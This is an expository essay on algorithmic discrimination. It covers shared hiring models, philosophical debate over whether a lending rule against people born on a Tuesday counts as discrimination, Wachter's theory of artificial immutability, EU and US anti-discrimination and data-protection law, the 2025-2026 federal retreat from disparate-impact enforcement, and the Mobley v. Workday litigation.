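Breaking up a dominant vendor, which Creel and Hellman also support, would help less if its competitors trained on the same data. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that employers would need models that differ in more than which company made them. Bone and colleagues propose that companies create their own data for later training instead of relying on common public datasets.

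Employers may have little incentive to do this. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of organisations can make worse decisions overall by all adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the one each would otherwise use. Two employers with separate models have two independent estimates of each candidate. If they share a model, they have only one estimate, and both act on its mistakes.

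Combining the models can recover that information. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, employers made the best hires when they all used an average of many independent estimates. Separate models did almost as well, and one ordinary shared model did worst. The average is more accurate, but it again gives every employer the same ranking. To build it, someone would have to collect all the information the separate models use, which may cost too much.

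Separate models have another advantage when they learn from results. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing between two options based on past outcomes, much as players did in the hiring game. If everyone shared the same record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Groups with separate records identified the better option more often.

Variety in how firms rank applicants also favours people who can send many applications. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, when firms ranked applicants independently at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same language model, that person was only about twice as likely to get a job. Successful applicants also got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model, because the people at the top of the shared ranking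 received several offers and could choose.

An employer can't judge this trade-off alone, because it doesn't know what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues could measure it only because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier across all its clients. Regulators could ask other vendors for similar records, but following people who apply through several vendors would require linking the vendors' data, which creates privacy risks.

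## Is it discrimination if the group has no social meaning?

Suppose 700 people apply to a lender with identical files, except that 100 of them were born on a Tuesday. The lender's model gives those 100 a 21% risk of default and the other 600 a 17.5% risk. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses everyone born on a Tuesday and nobody else. As a group, these people have no name and no history of mistreatment, and many of them probably don't know what day of the week they were born on.

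The details of the case can vary. If the scores are accurate, 21 of the 100 would default. With the lender's usual $500 gain on a repaid loan and $2,000 loss on a default, refusing them all saves $2,500 and turns away 79 people who would have repaid. If the pattern is instead an accident of the old records and everyone's true risk is 18%, the lender gives up $5,000 in profit and turns away 82 people who would have repaid. One lender or all of them might use the rule, and they might publish it or keep it secret.

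Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule counts as discrimination and about whether the lender does anything wrong by using it. These are separate questions, because a lender could wrong these applicants without discriminating against them, and some definitions of discrimination include acts that aren't wrong.

### The salience condition

In the basic sense described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. Every version of the Tuesday rule does this. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that the trait must define a socially salient group. A group is salient if people's perceived membership of it matters to "the structure of social interactions across a wide range of social contexts". Race and sex qualify because they affect how people fare with employers, shops, universities and the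 police. Eye colour and star signs don't, and neither does the day of the week someone was born.

Lippert-Rasmussen sets this limit partly because the word would otherwise cover too much. An employer who hires only relatives disadvantages everyone else because of a trait they share, but most people would call this nepotism. He also wants a definition that fits how people use the word, which is usually to accuse someone. He therefore proposes that an act is discriminatory only if it belongs to a widespread pattern of similar acts and is harmful or disrespectful for that reason. Much of the harm, in his view, builds up over many acts. Someone refused a loan because of race meets similar refusals elsewhere, whereas someone refused because of a birthday meets that treatment from only one lender.

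Eidelson rejects the condition that the group must have social meaning. He thinks that hiring people by hair or eye colour is discrimination, though he leaves open whether it is wrong. One of his examples is an American law that forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate based on genetic information. Society has not traditionally stigmatised people with a genetic predisposition to disease, but "discrimination" seems a natural word for refusing to hire them. According to Wachter, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this group should not have such protection. Eidelson also objects to putting moral limits into the definition, because if people restrict the word to rules they already think wrong, their moral assumptions may escape scrutiny.

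Others who think any trait can be a ground of discrimination add that the trait must be irrelevant to the decision-maker's goal. On this view, the accidental Tuesday rule is discriminatory and the accurate one is not. But a restaurant owner with racist customers may lose money by hiring staff of a certain race. Refusing to hire people of that race is still discrimination, even though race is relevant to profit, so accuracy can't decide whether a rule discriminates.

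Secrecy is another problem for the salience condition. If every lender secretly uses the Tuesday rule, people born on a Tuesday can't borrow, but nobody treats them differently at work or in shops, so the group never becomes salient. If the lenders publish the rule, landlords and employers may start to ask for birthdays, and the group might become salient. Publishing the rule could therefore turn the same refusals into discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen could accept this result, because the landlords and employers would be doing additional harm. But he would then have to deny that the secret rule is discrimination, even though its victims are the least able to complain.

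The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan partly avoids this problem by defining a group more loosely. He doesn't require members to know that they belong, and he looks for a substantial and lasting disadvantage, usually in more than one area of life. Exclusion from all credit could meet that test, because it also affects where people can live and whether they can start a business.

### Disrespect, demeaning messages and harm

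Even if the Tuesday rule is discrimination, we still need to explain what would make it wrong. One account is that discrimination is wrong when it disrespects people. In an early version, by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, the discriminator acts on a false belief that the victims have less moral worth. But the lender could use the Tuesday rule without anyone there believing this about people born on a Tuesday.

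Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that a false belief is what matters. He asks readers to suppose that animals are the moral equals of humans, and to compare two scientists who do painful experiments on them. One believes animals are inferior, and the other believes they are equals. The second scientist is no more respectful than the first.

Eidelson's account, which doesn't depend on such a belief, says that people show disrespect when they fail to give someone's interests proper weight in deciding what to do. They can do this because of almost any trait, including a favourite colour. It makes no difference whether others do the same, so it doesn't matter whether one lender or every lender uses the Tuesday rule. A lender that knows the pattern is an accident, and leaves it in place because few people will complain, disrespects the applicants it affects. It is harder to accuse a lender of disrespect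 if it has checked that the pattern is real and considered each applicant's income and repayment record.

When a model makes the decisions, the lender's staff may never have thought about birthdays. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that negligence can be disrespectful too, because a person who doesn't consider how a policy affects others fails to treat their interests as equally important. A lender that never checks which applicants its model rejects could be negligent in this way.

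Hellman instead argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans people if its social meaning is that they have lower status, regardless of what the decision-maker intended or how the victims feel. The encyclopedia contrasts firing a woman because of her sex with firing her because of the number of syllables in her surname. Only the first carries an insulting message, because of how employers have treated women. The Tuesday rule carries no such message either.

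Hellman also requires the discriminator to have power over the victim. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky questions whether a single encounter with a bank involves enough power, but thinks it may if the applicant has no alternative. If every lender used the Tuesday rule, the lenders would have that power, but the rule would still carry no demeaning message unless people came to see the birthday as a sign of bad character. Critics of Hellman's account doubt that social meaning matters by itself. A tourist who innocently uses an insulting foreign word and hurts nobody doesn't clearly do anything wrong.

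If discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, the number of lenders matters a lot. Creel and Hellman's demand for a justification applies if every lender uses the Tuesday rule, but not if only one does. Accuracy matters less, because 79 reliable payers are refused in one version and 82 in the other. But an applicant refused because of a low income suffers the same loss, so harm alone doesn't explain what is wrong with using birthdays.

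Lippert-Rasmussen and the philosopher Richard Arneson give more weight to harm to people who are already badly off. On this view, the Tuesday rule is less serious than racial exclusion, at least until years without credit have made people born on a Tuesday poorer than everyone else.

Moreau thinks that if a government did not provide basic goods to a random set of people with nothing in common, it would fail to treat them as equals, but this would not be wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Wachter wants the law to cover such people anyway.

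### Wachter's argument

Wachter's theory of artificial immutability can be set out in five steps:

1. Discrimination law aims to let people pursue their own goals in life, with fair access to goods such as education, work, housing, health care and credit.
2. For this, people need some control over decisions about those goods. They have to be able to find out what counts and act on it.
3. Sorting people into algorithmic groups takes away that control, even when people could in principle change the traits involved.
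4. The law already objects to decisions based on traits that people can't control, such as age, unless the decision-maker has a good justification.
5. It should therefore object in the same way to decisions based on traits that people can't control in practice.

She argues from the law's aims because she concedes that algorithmic groups usually fail the four tests that scholars use to decide which groups deserve protection.

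The first test is whether the trait is immutable, though scholars usually also include fundamental choices such as religion. Owning a dog is neither immutable nor a fundamental choice. Being born on a Tuesday is immutable, but that may not be enough. Star signs are also immutable, and the legal scholar Patrick Shin argues that decisions based on them are not discrimination in the legal sense.

The test of irrelevance doesn't help either, because the software is designed to find correlations and can make any feature it uses look relevant. Historical oppression is another test, but dog owners have not suffered it, and a group that exists for a few weeks has no time to build up a history. The last test is social salience, and the Oxford Internet Institute, where Wachter works, gives "people who scroll slowly" as an example of a group that lacks it.

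Wachter also concedes that these decisions don't involve the assumption that one group is superior to another, which she finds behind every major account of wrongful discrimination. A lender can charge dog owners more without considering them inferior. Courts usually compare the victim with someone from a better-treated group, but in these cases it may be unclear who that would be.

What remains is the interest in control. Wachter proposes that a good criterion for important decisions has four marks:

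- It is stable, so that a plan made today still makes sense when the decision comes.
- It is transparent, so that people know what to plan for.
- It is empirically coherent, which means that it has a proven or at least an intuitive link to what the decision is about.
- It is normatively and ethically acceptable.

School grades come fairly close to meeting these conditions as a criterion for university admission. Pupils know years in advance that grades will count, and can see why. Wachter acknowledges that grading can be biased by race and sex, so even grades may not meet the last condition.

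She then gives five sources of artificial immutability. The table applies them to the lender's rule against people who applied after midnight, used the browser that came with the device, and typed their names without capitals.

| Source | Why people lose control | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | They don't know what information counts or which group they are in | The lender keeps its rule secret |
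| Vagueness | They get an explanation that is too general to act on | The lender says only that it considers "online behaviour" |
| Instability | The criteria change unpredictably | The next model asks about adverts instead of the time of day |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The software records things they don't choose or notice | The website logs the browser automatically |
| Lack of a social concept | They have no idea or word with which to make sense of the group | Nobody thinks of these applicants as a kind of person |

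### Why publishing the rule may not help

Many proposals for governing AI would give people more information about decisions. Wachter thinks this is only a partial remedy, because people want the information mainly to plan. Telling job applicants that interview software tracks their eyes doesn't give them control over how their eyes move. If the lender in the Tuesday case published its whole rule, applicants would know exactly why it had refused them but still couldn't do anything about it.

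Information helps more against opacity and vagueness. If the lender announced that it marks down applicants who type their names in lower case, they could start using capitals, at least until the lender dropped the clue because it no longer worked.

Wachter measures transparency by how much control it gives the individual, but transparency can also help people act together. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling isolates people. They can't easily share and compare experiences, so they find it harder to develop the concepts they need to recognise a new kind of harm. If the lender published the Tuesday rule, the people it had refused couldn't change their birthdays, but they could find each other and campaign against the rule.

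### Is lack of control enough?

Wachter's first step is fairly easy to accept, because it draws on an aim that rival theories of discrimination law share. The link between whether people control a trait and whether it is wrong to judge them by it is more doubtful. Airlines may reject pilots with poor eyesight, and universities may select for intelligence, though applicants control neither. Control doesn't make a criterion acceptable either. A worker could change her religion or avoid becoming pregnant, but an employer has no right to expect her to do so.

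Wachter accepts all of this. She says her theory shows only that people lack control, and leaves open whether a decision-maker is justified in using the trait. The theory can therefore establish at most that the lender owes a justification.

For the justification, she relies on a "right to reasonable inferences" that she and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed. An organisation would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for inferences, that the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that its data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could also challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

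A lender with an accurate Tuesday rule could meet the requirement of reliability, but it would still have to show that birthdays are an acceptable basis for lending, and the four marks don't settle that. A published rule about birthdays can be stable and transparent. It is empirically coherent if a reliable correlation is enough, but may not be if the lender must also find a cause. Wachter says a normatively acceptable criterion must comply with social norms and laws, including discrimination law. But the theory is meant to settle whether discrimination law should forbid the rule in the first place.

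Requiring an intuitive link is also a weak safeguard, because stereotypes can feel intuitive and real causes can seem strange. People in the Dutch survey judged less logical insurance practices to be less fair. This shows that many share Wachter's reaction, but not that people can use intuition to distinguish sound criteria from prejudiced ones.

The cost to the lender of dropping the rule may be a better guide. In the accurate version, ignoring birthdays would lower its profit on the 700 loans by $2,500, or less than $4 a loan. If every lender used the same rule, 79 reliable payers would be shut out of credit for a very small saving. A rule that prevented much larger losses would be easier to defend, even if applicants had no more control over the trait it used.

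### Does the theory condemn most prediction?

Borrowers can try to pay on time, but they can't control a recession or an illness that keeps them from working. Most have only a vague idea of how a credit score weighs their records, and the lender may change the weights. An ordinary credit score is therefore artificially immutable to some degree, and so is almost any model that combines many features.

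Objecting to such models would be absurd in medicine. Hospitals use blood tests and X-ray pixels because they reveal things that patients can't control. If a model uses them to find the sickest patients for extra care, nobody wants patients to be able to influence the result.

Wachter can avoid this conclusion by saying that the hospital has an easy justification, which fits her view that justification depends on context. But then nearly all predictive models would need a justification and many would easily have one, so the theory's practical effect depends on how demanding the standard of justification is. Opacity is also a matter of degree, so a court would need to decide how much of it makes a trait immutable.

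The theory is most useful for rules like the one in the table. Each applicant could have typed a capital letter or applied after lunch, so no trait would count as immutable if each were tested separately. Wachter's account explains why these applicants are still almost as helpless as people refused a loan because of their age.

### Would a lottery be fairer?

Suppose the lender has enough money for only 600 of the 700 applicants, who all have a true risk of 18%. It could refuse the 100 born on a Tuesday or pick 100 to refuse by lottery. If the same people apply five times, the Tuesday rule refuses the same 100 every time. With a lottery, each person has a one in seven chance of being refused each time. About 54% of them are refused at least once, but the chance that a given person is refused all five times is 1 in 16,807.

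Nobody can control a lottery, and its results are unrelated to who will repay. Its odds are stable and the lender can publish them, but a published Tuesday rule can be just as stable. If the lottery is fairer, Wachter's marks don't explain why. A more likely reason is that it spreads refusals across applicants.

A lottery also differs from the Tuesday rule in what causes the refusals. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen uses a definition that isn't restricted to salient groups, though he chooses it for convenience and thinks people can reasonably disagree about it. Even under this definition, membership of the group has to cause the worse treatment in a suitable way, so if all the losers of one draw happened to have been born on a Tuesday, the lottery would not have discriminated against them.

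A lottery makes little sense when the lender has enough money for everyone. With the accurate scores, approving all 700 people would earn $35,000. Refusing 100 of them by lottery would earn $30,000 on average, and the Tuesday rule would earn $37,500. A lender that wanted to avoid burdening people because of their birthdays should ignore birthdays.

### Protecting individuals instead of groups

The philosopher Zeiser also discusses people born on a Tuesday, and tests for discrimination by asking whether they are systematically disadvantaged. By this test, "discrimination" would be an adequate description if every lender refused them loans, even though the group has no social meaning, but a refusal by only one lender would probably be too limited a disadvantage to count.

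Zeiser adds that nobody has the information to tell whether any real algorithmic group is systematically disadvantaged, which makes such groups hard to protect. Zeiser therefore recommends preventing algorithms from placing a disproportionate burden on particular individuals.

This approach suits groups that keep changing. Suppose a lender refuses a woman in January because she applied at night, in March because a new model marks down applicants who use her browser, and in June because she arrived through an advert. None of the three groups may last long enough to suffer systematic disadvantage, but the same woman has been refused three times. This would appear in a record of her applications but not in a report on each group.

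The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such groups are rare, because organisations don't keep statistics on groups they have never identified. The researchers who studied pymetrics could measure repeated rejection by following individuals, but they couldn't measure how much of it was justified.

Zeiser's proposal, like Wachter's theory, lacks a standard for what counts as a good reason to refuse someone. A person refused by every lender for having no income bears as heavy a burden as a reliable payer refused by every lender for being born on a Tuesday. Lenders may have good reason to refuse the person with no income, but a regulator would need such a standard to call only the other person's burden disproportionate.

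### New categories and old exclusions

Mann and Matzner are less willing to wait for proof that a new group is disadvantaged everywhere. They argue that discrimination was never only about errors, and that even where a difference is real, "we might better not differentiate along" it. This is their answer to the objection that an accurate system only tracks real differences, and that anyone it misjudges is the victim of an individual error.

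They also don't want to forbid every distinction, so they need a way to identify the harmful ones. They propose looking at who is in a new category and where those people stand in society, and asking whether the category helps exclude people who already have little power or visibility. For example, profiling might regularly select certain travellers for extra checks, so that they lose time and come under suspicion. This suggests how a category with no social meaning could acquire a meaning of the kind Hellman considers demeaning.

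Mann and Matzner take part of their approach from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who showed that Black women can suffer discrimination that neither Black men nor white women experience. She also pointed out that statistics may not reveal this discrimination, because the data don't exist or the numbers are too small. Mann and Matzner expect both problems to be worse for groups defined by many features.

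Mann and Matzner also draw on post-colonial theory about how colonial governments used data to control people and decide who belonged. In their view, algorithmic profiling continues many of these practices. Their main example is data-based border control, which affects asylum claims and can lead to detention. Like Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, their argument connects a present decision with an older wrong, but they focus on how institutions exercise power over a whole category of people.

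Suppose officials record 1 January as the birthday of refugees who arrive without papers. That day was a Tuesday in 1980, 1985 and 1991, so the Tuesday rule would affect many refugees born around those years, whatever their actual birthdays. A lender that checked only whether the pattern was accurate would not notice this, but one that asked who these applicants were might.

But in that version, the birthday is partly a proxy for being a refugee. The border examples also concern migrants, whom states already exclude in other ways. They support the claim that new categories often deepen existing inequality, but give less reason to object to a category whose members have nothing else in common. For people in such a category, the most relevant part of Mann and Matzner's proposal is that anyone should be able to challenge an algorithmic decision and seek redress without first showing that they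 belong to a protected group.

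## Which groups the law protects

In Europe and the United States, people usually can't challenge a decision as discrimination unless they can connect it to a listed ground, such as race, sex, age or disability. Wachter concludes that the law doesn't protect groups that algorithms create unless someone can link them to a group on the list.

The lender's decision tree refused 200 people because they applied at night, used a certain browser and typed their names without capitals. They had the same mix of sexes, ages and races as other borrowers, so nobody could argue that the rule disadvantaged a listed group more than others. They would have no discrimination claim even if every lender used the rule for ten years. If 160 of the 200 had been women, the women could have brought a claim, and the lender would have had to justify its rule.

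### Closed lists in the European Union

The EU's main equality directives cover six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Only the rules on sex and race extend beyond work to shops and services. A car-hire firm that turns away older customers therefore breaks none of these directives, though it may break national law.

Judges have refused to add to the list of protected grounds. Sonia Chacón Navas lost her job with a catering company in Spain after eight months on sick leave. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that sickness as such was not an additional ground on which discrimination was prohibited.

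The same issue came up when a Danish municipality dismissed Karsten Kaltoft, a childminder, who blamed his obesity for the decision. He was the only childminder to lose his job, but it was uncertain how far his weight had mattered, according to the commentary *Case C-354/13 Kaltoft v Municipality of Billund*. In *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no general principle in EU law against discrimination because of obesity. Kaltoft could succeed only if his obesity amounted to a disability, meaning it hindered his working life over a long period.

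Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is worded more broadly, forbidding discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. The court's adviser in Kaltoft's case, whose opinion appears in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU*, accepted that these words alone might support a wider principle. But the Charter binds national authorities only when they apply EU law, and it doesn't extend that law to new areas, so the wording did not help Kaltoft.

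A claimant doesn't always have to belong to the listed group. Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, said that her employer treated her badly because she cared for a disabled son. In 2008 the court held that the ban on direct disability discrimination could protect her, though she was not disabled. In 2015 it applied similar reasoning in a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had put meters in a mainly Roma district at least six metres up, too high for customers to read. The court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the race directive. If a model marks down a whole neighbourhood because of its ethnic make-up, these rulings may help everyone who lives there. They don't help the lender's 200 applicants, whose treatment has no connection with a listed group.

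Combinations of listed grounds have also caused difficulty. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension. The scheme required members to marry or enter a civil partnership before they turned 60, but Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after he had turned 60. In 2016 the court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and it refused to treat the combination as a new category.

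This matters for models like the one that accepted only Black men and white women. It showed no gap by sex or race alone, so a claim of indirect discrimination based on either would fail. A rejected Black woman might still prove direct sex discrimination by showing that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another listed ground, but it covers only pay.

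### "Other status" in the human rights convention

The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court, has an open list of protected grounds. Article 14 names grounds such as sex, race, religion and property, and ends with "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights has read those words broadly. In *Clift v United Kingdom* (2010), it applied them to a prisoner who faced an extra requirement for early release because his sentence was longer than 15 years.

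An algorithmic group could therefore have a better chance under Article 14, but the article applies only when the treatment falls within the scope of another Convention right, such as respect for private life. Claimants bring cases against states, so someone refused a loan would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them from the lender. The court also looks for an identifiable characteristic, which could be hard to show for a group whose boundary depends on 5,000 word counts.

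Even a group that qualifies may not get much protection. The court demands very weighty reasons for treating people differently by race or sex, but often gives states more freedom to do so on less suspect grounds. A welfare office might find it easier to justify using an odd but accurate predictor than using sex.

### Protection that doesn't depend on a group

Data-protection law gives rights to individuals, whatever group they belong to. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made entirely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain human review and contest the decision.

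In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Schufa's credit scores could count as automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on them. In 2025 it held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach a result. Each of the lender's 200 applicants could use these rights without knowing about the other 199. But the explanation might only confirm that the lender had applied its rule correctly. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair, but it has no clear test for when an accurate correlation is a bad reason to refuse a loan.

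The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Auditors need this data to check for bias. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems limited permission to process it to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's sensitive list, so providers do not need this permission to use them.

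High-risk uses under the AI Act include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The act requires providers to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The discrimination test is limited to the groups on the closed lists, while the fundamental-rights test could cover more. The act as adopted set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027 at the latest, and allowing more developers and users of AI to process sensitive data for bias checks.

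The AI Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, can directly protect unlisted groups. In social scoring, an organisation rates people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A landlord who rejected people because of a score based on their years of video gaming might break this rule. The ban less clearly covers a loan model that uses how someone filled in today's application, because the model may not rate people over time.

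Consumer credit may become an exception to the closed lists. Under a 2023 directive that applies from 20 November 2026, lenders' conditions must not discriminate on any ground referred to in Article 21 of the Charter. If courts read this to include grounds that Article 21 doesn't name, the lender's 200 applicants could argue that they were discriminated against. The lender could reply that the directive allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them, and point to the group's 30% default rate.

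### How an American disparate-impact claim works

American employment law also has a closed list of protected characteristics. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate laws cover age and disability. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII can forbid a neutral requirement even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had no significant link to job performance.

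Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a listed ground.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
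3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb: if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines don't cover age, but applying the rule to the earlier example of résumés written with and without AI shows how comparing groups by a listed ground can miss the group that fares worst. In that example, 32.5% of older applicants and 37% of younger ones made the shortlist, a ratio of 0.88, which passes. Applicants who wrote without AI had a 25% chance of making the shortlist and those who used it had a 40% chance. That ratio, 0.63, would fail, but the law doesn't list writing without AI as a protected ground.

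People outside a listed group sometimes benefit from a claim brought by someone in it. When an employer has to drop a useless diploma requirement because it excludes Black applicants, white applicants without diplomas can get the job too. An algorithmic group could benefit in the same way if a rule that harmed its members also harmed women more than men. If the rule affected no listed group more than others, nobody could bring a claim.

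### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* quotes the order's instruction to agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and regulations to the extent that they include such liability. The order also directed the Attorney General to start repealing or amending disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which forbids discrimination in federally funded programmes. Many departments have such rules, including Transportation, Education, and Health and Human Services.

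The Justice Department published its repeal of parts of its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its credit rules in April 2026, adopting reasoning close to the FTC's view that the federal credit statute doesn't authorise claims based on effects. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* that the FTC promised on 7 August to bring no more disparate-impact claims. The firm also lists the housing department among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from disparate impact.

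The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which were still in effect in June 2026. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that a final rule to rescind them is on the agency's agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change existing law. The EEOC already withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026.

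Agencies can stop enforcing a law, but they can't repeal it. As American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes, disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII. Elsewhere its legal basis is weaker, so the retreat has different effects:

| Area | Basis for disparate-impact claims | Effect of the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, Title VII | The statute since 1991 | Workers can still sue |
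| Housing | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute in 2015 | Tenants and buyers can still sue |
| Credit | Mainly agency rules and a disputed reading of the statute | Borrowers have a harder argument |
| Federally funded programmes, Title VI | Agency rules | Little remains once an agency repeals its rule, because private people have been unable to enforce these rules since 2001 |

The FTC mainly argues that disparate-impact law pushes organisations to discriminate by race. If a test produces a racial gap, the safest response may be to adjust the results until the gap disappears. Both the FTC and the Office of Legal Counsel cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted,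 because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

The FTC also argues that almost every requirement affects some group more than another, which gives officials too much choice about whom to pursue. It objects to guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses when no better data exist. In its view, ordinary claims of intentional discrimination are enough, since judges have long experience of spotting false excuses.

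That last argument is weak for machine learning. A judge can look for the motive behind a manager's excuse, but there may be no motive to find when a model gives weight to a proxy that nobody chose. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues for keeping disparate impact, warning that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. The disparate-impact test makes the employer show that its software measures what the job requires.

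The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the test but make it much easier for employers to pass. In its view, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the law should target only practices that suggest intentional discrimination. A hiring model would usually pass, even if the recorded outcome were managers' prejudiced ratings, because training picks features that help predict that outcome. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts.

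The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning also creates a problem for employers who want to make their models fairer. Developers can often build several equally accurate models with different racial gaps, and the third step of a claim gives employers a reason to use the one with the smallest gap. But the Office treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer could therefore face a claim whether it chose a model to narrow the gap or used one with a larger gap.

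### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for its effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so may reproduce their biases. They also argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and disputes the claim about training.

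Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She found that Workday was not an "employment agency" but could be liable as an "agent" if employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

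The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lin reasoned that common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people, even if employers used its recommendations differently. At this early stage, the plaintiffs needed plausible allegations rather than proof. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, the game-based screening that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied. Workday told the court that the tool in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

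Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin ruled against Workday, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court later disagrees with her, much of the case could fail regardless of how the software treated older applicants.

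In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company can therefore test its software for bias without showing the results to the people it may have harmed.

On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law, including from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. She also let Jill Hughes pursue a disability claim, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. HR Dive reports that her claim concerns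 asthma and having survived cancer. If a model marked down everyone with a six-month gap in their work history, a cancer survivor could argue that the gap was a proxy for disability, but someone who had spent it travelling would have no such claim.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring class actions. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made all the decisions, that they configure its tools in different ways, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages.

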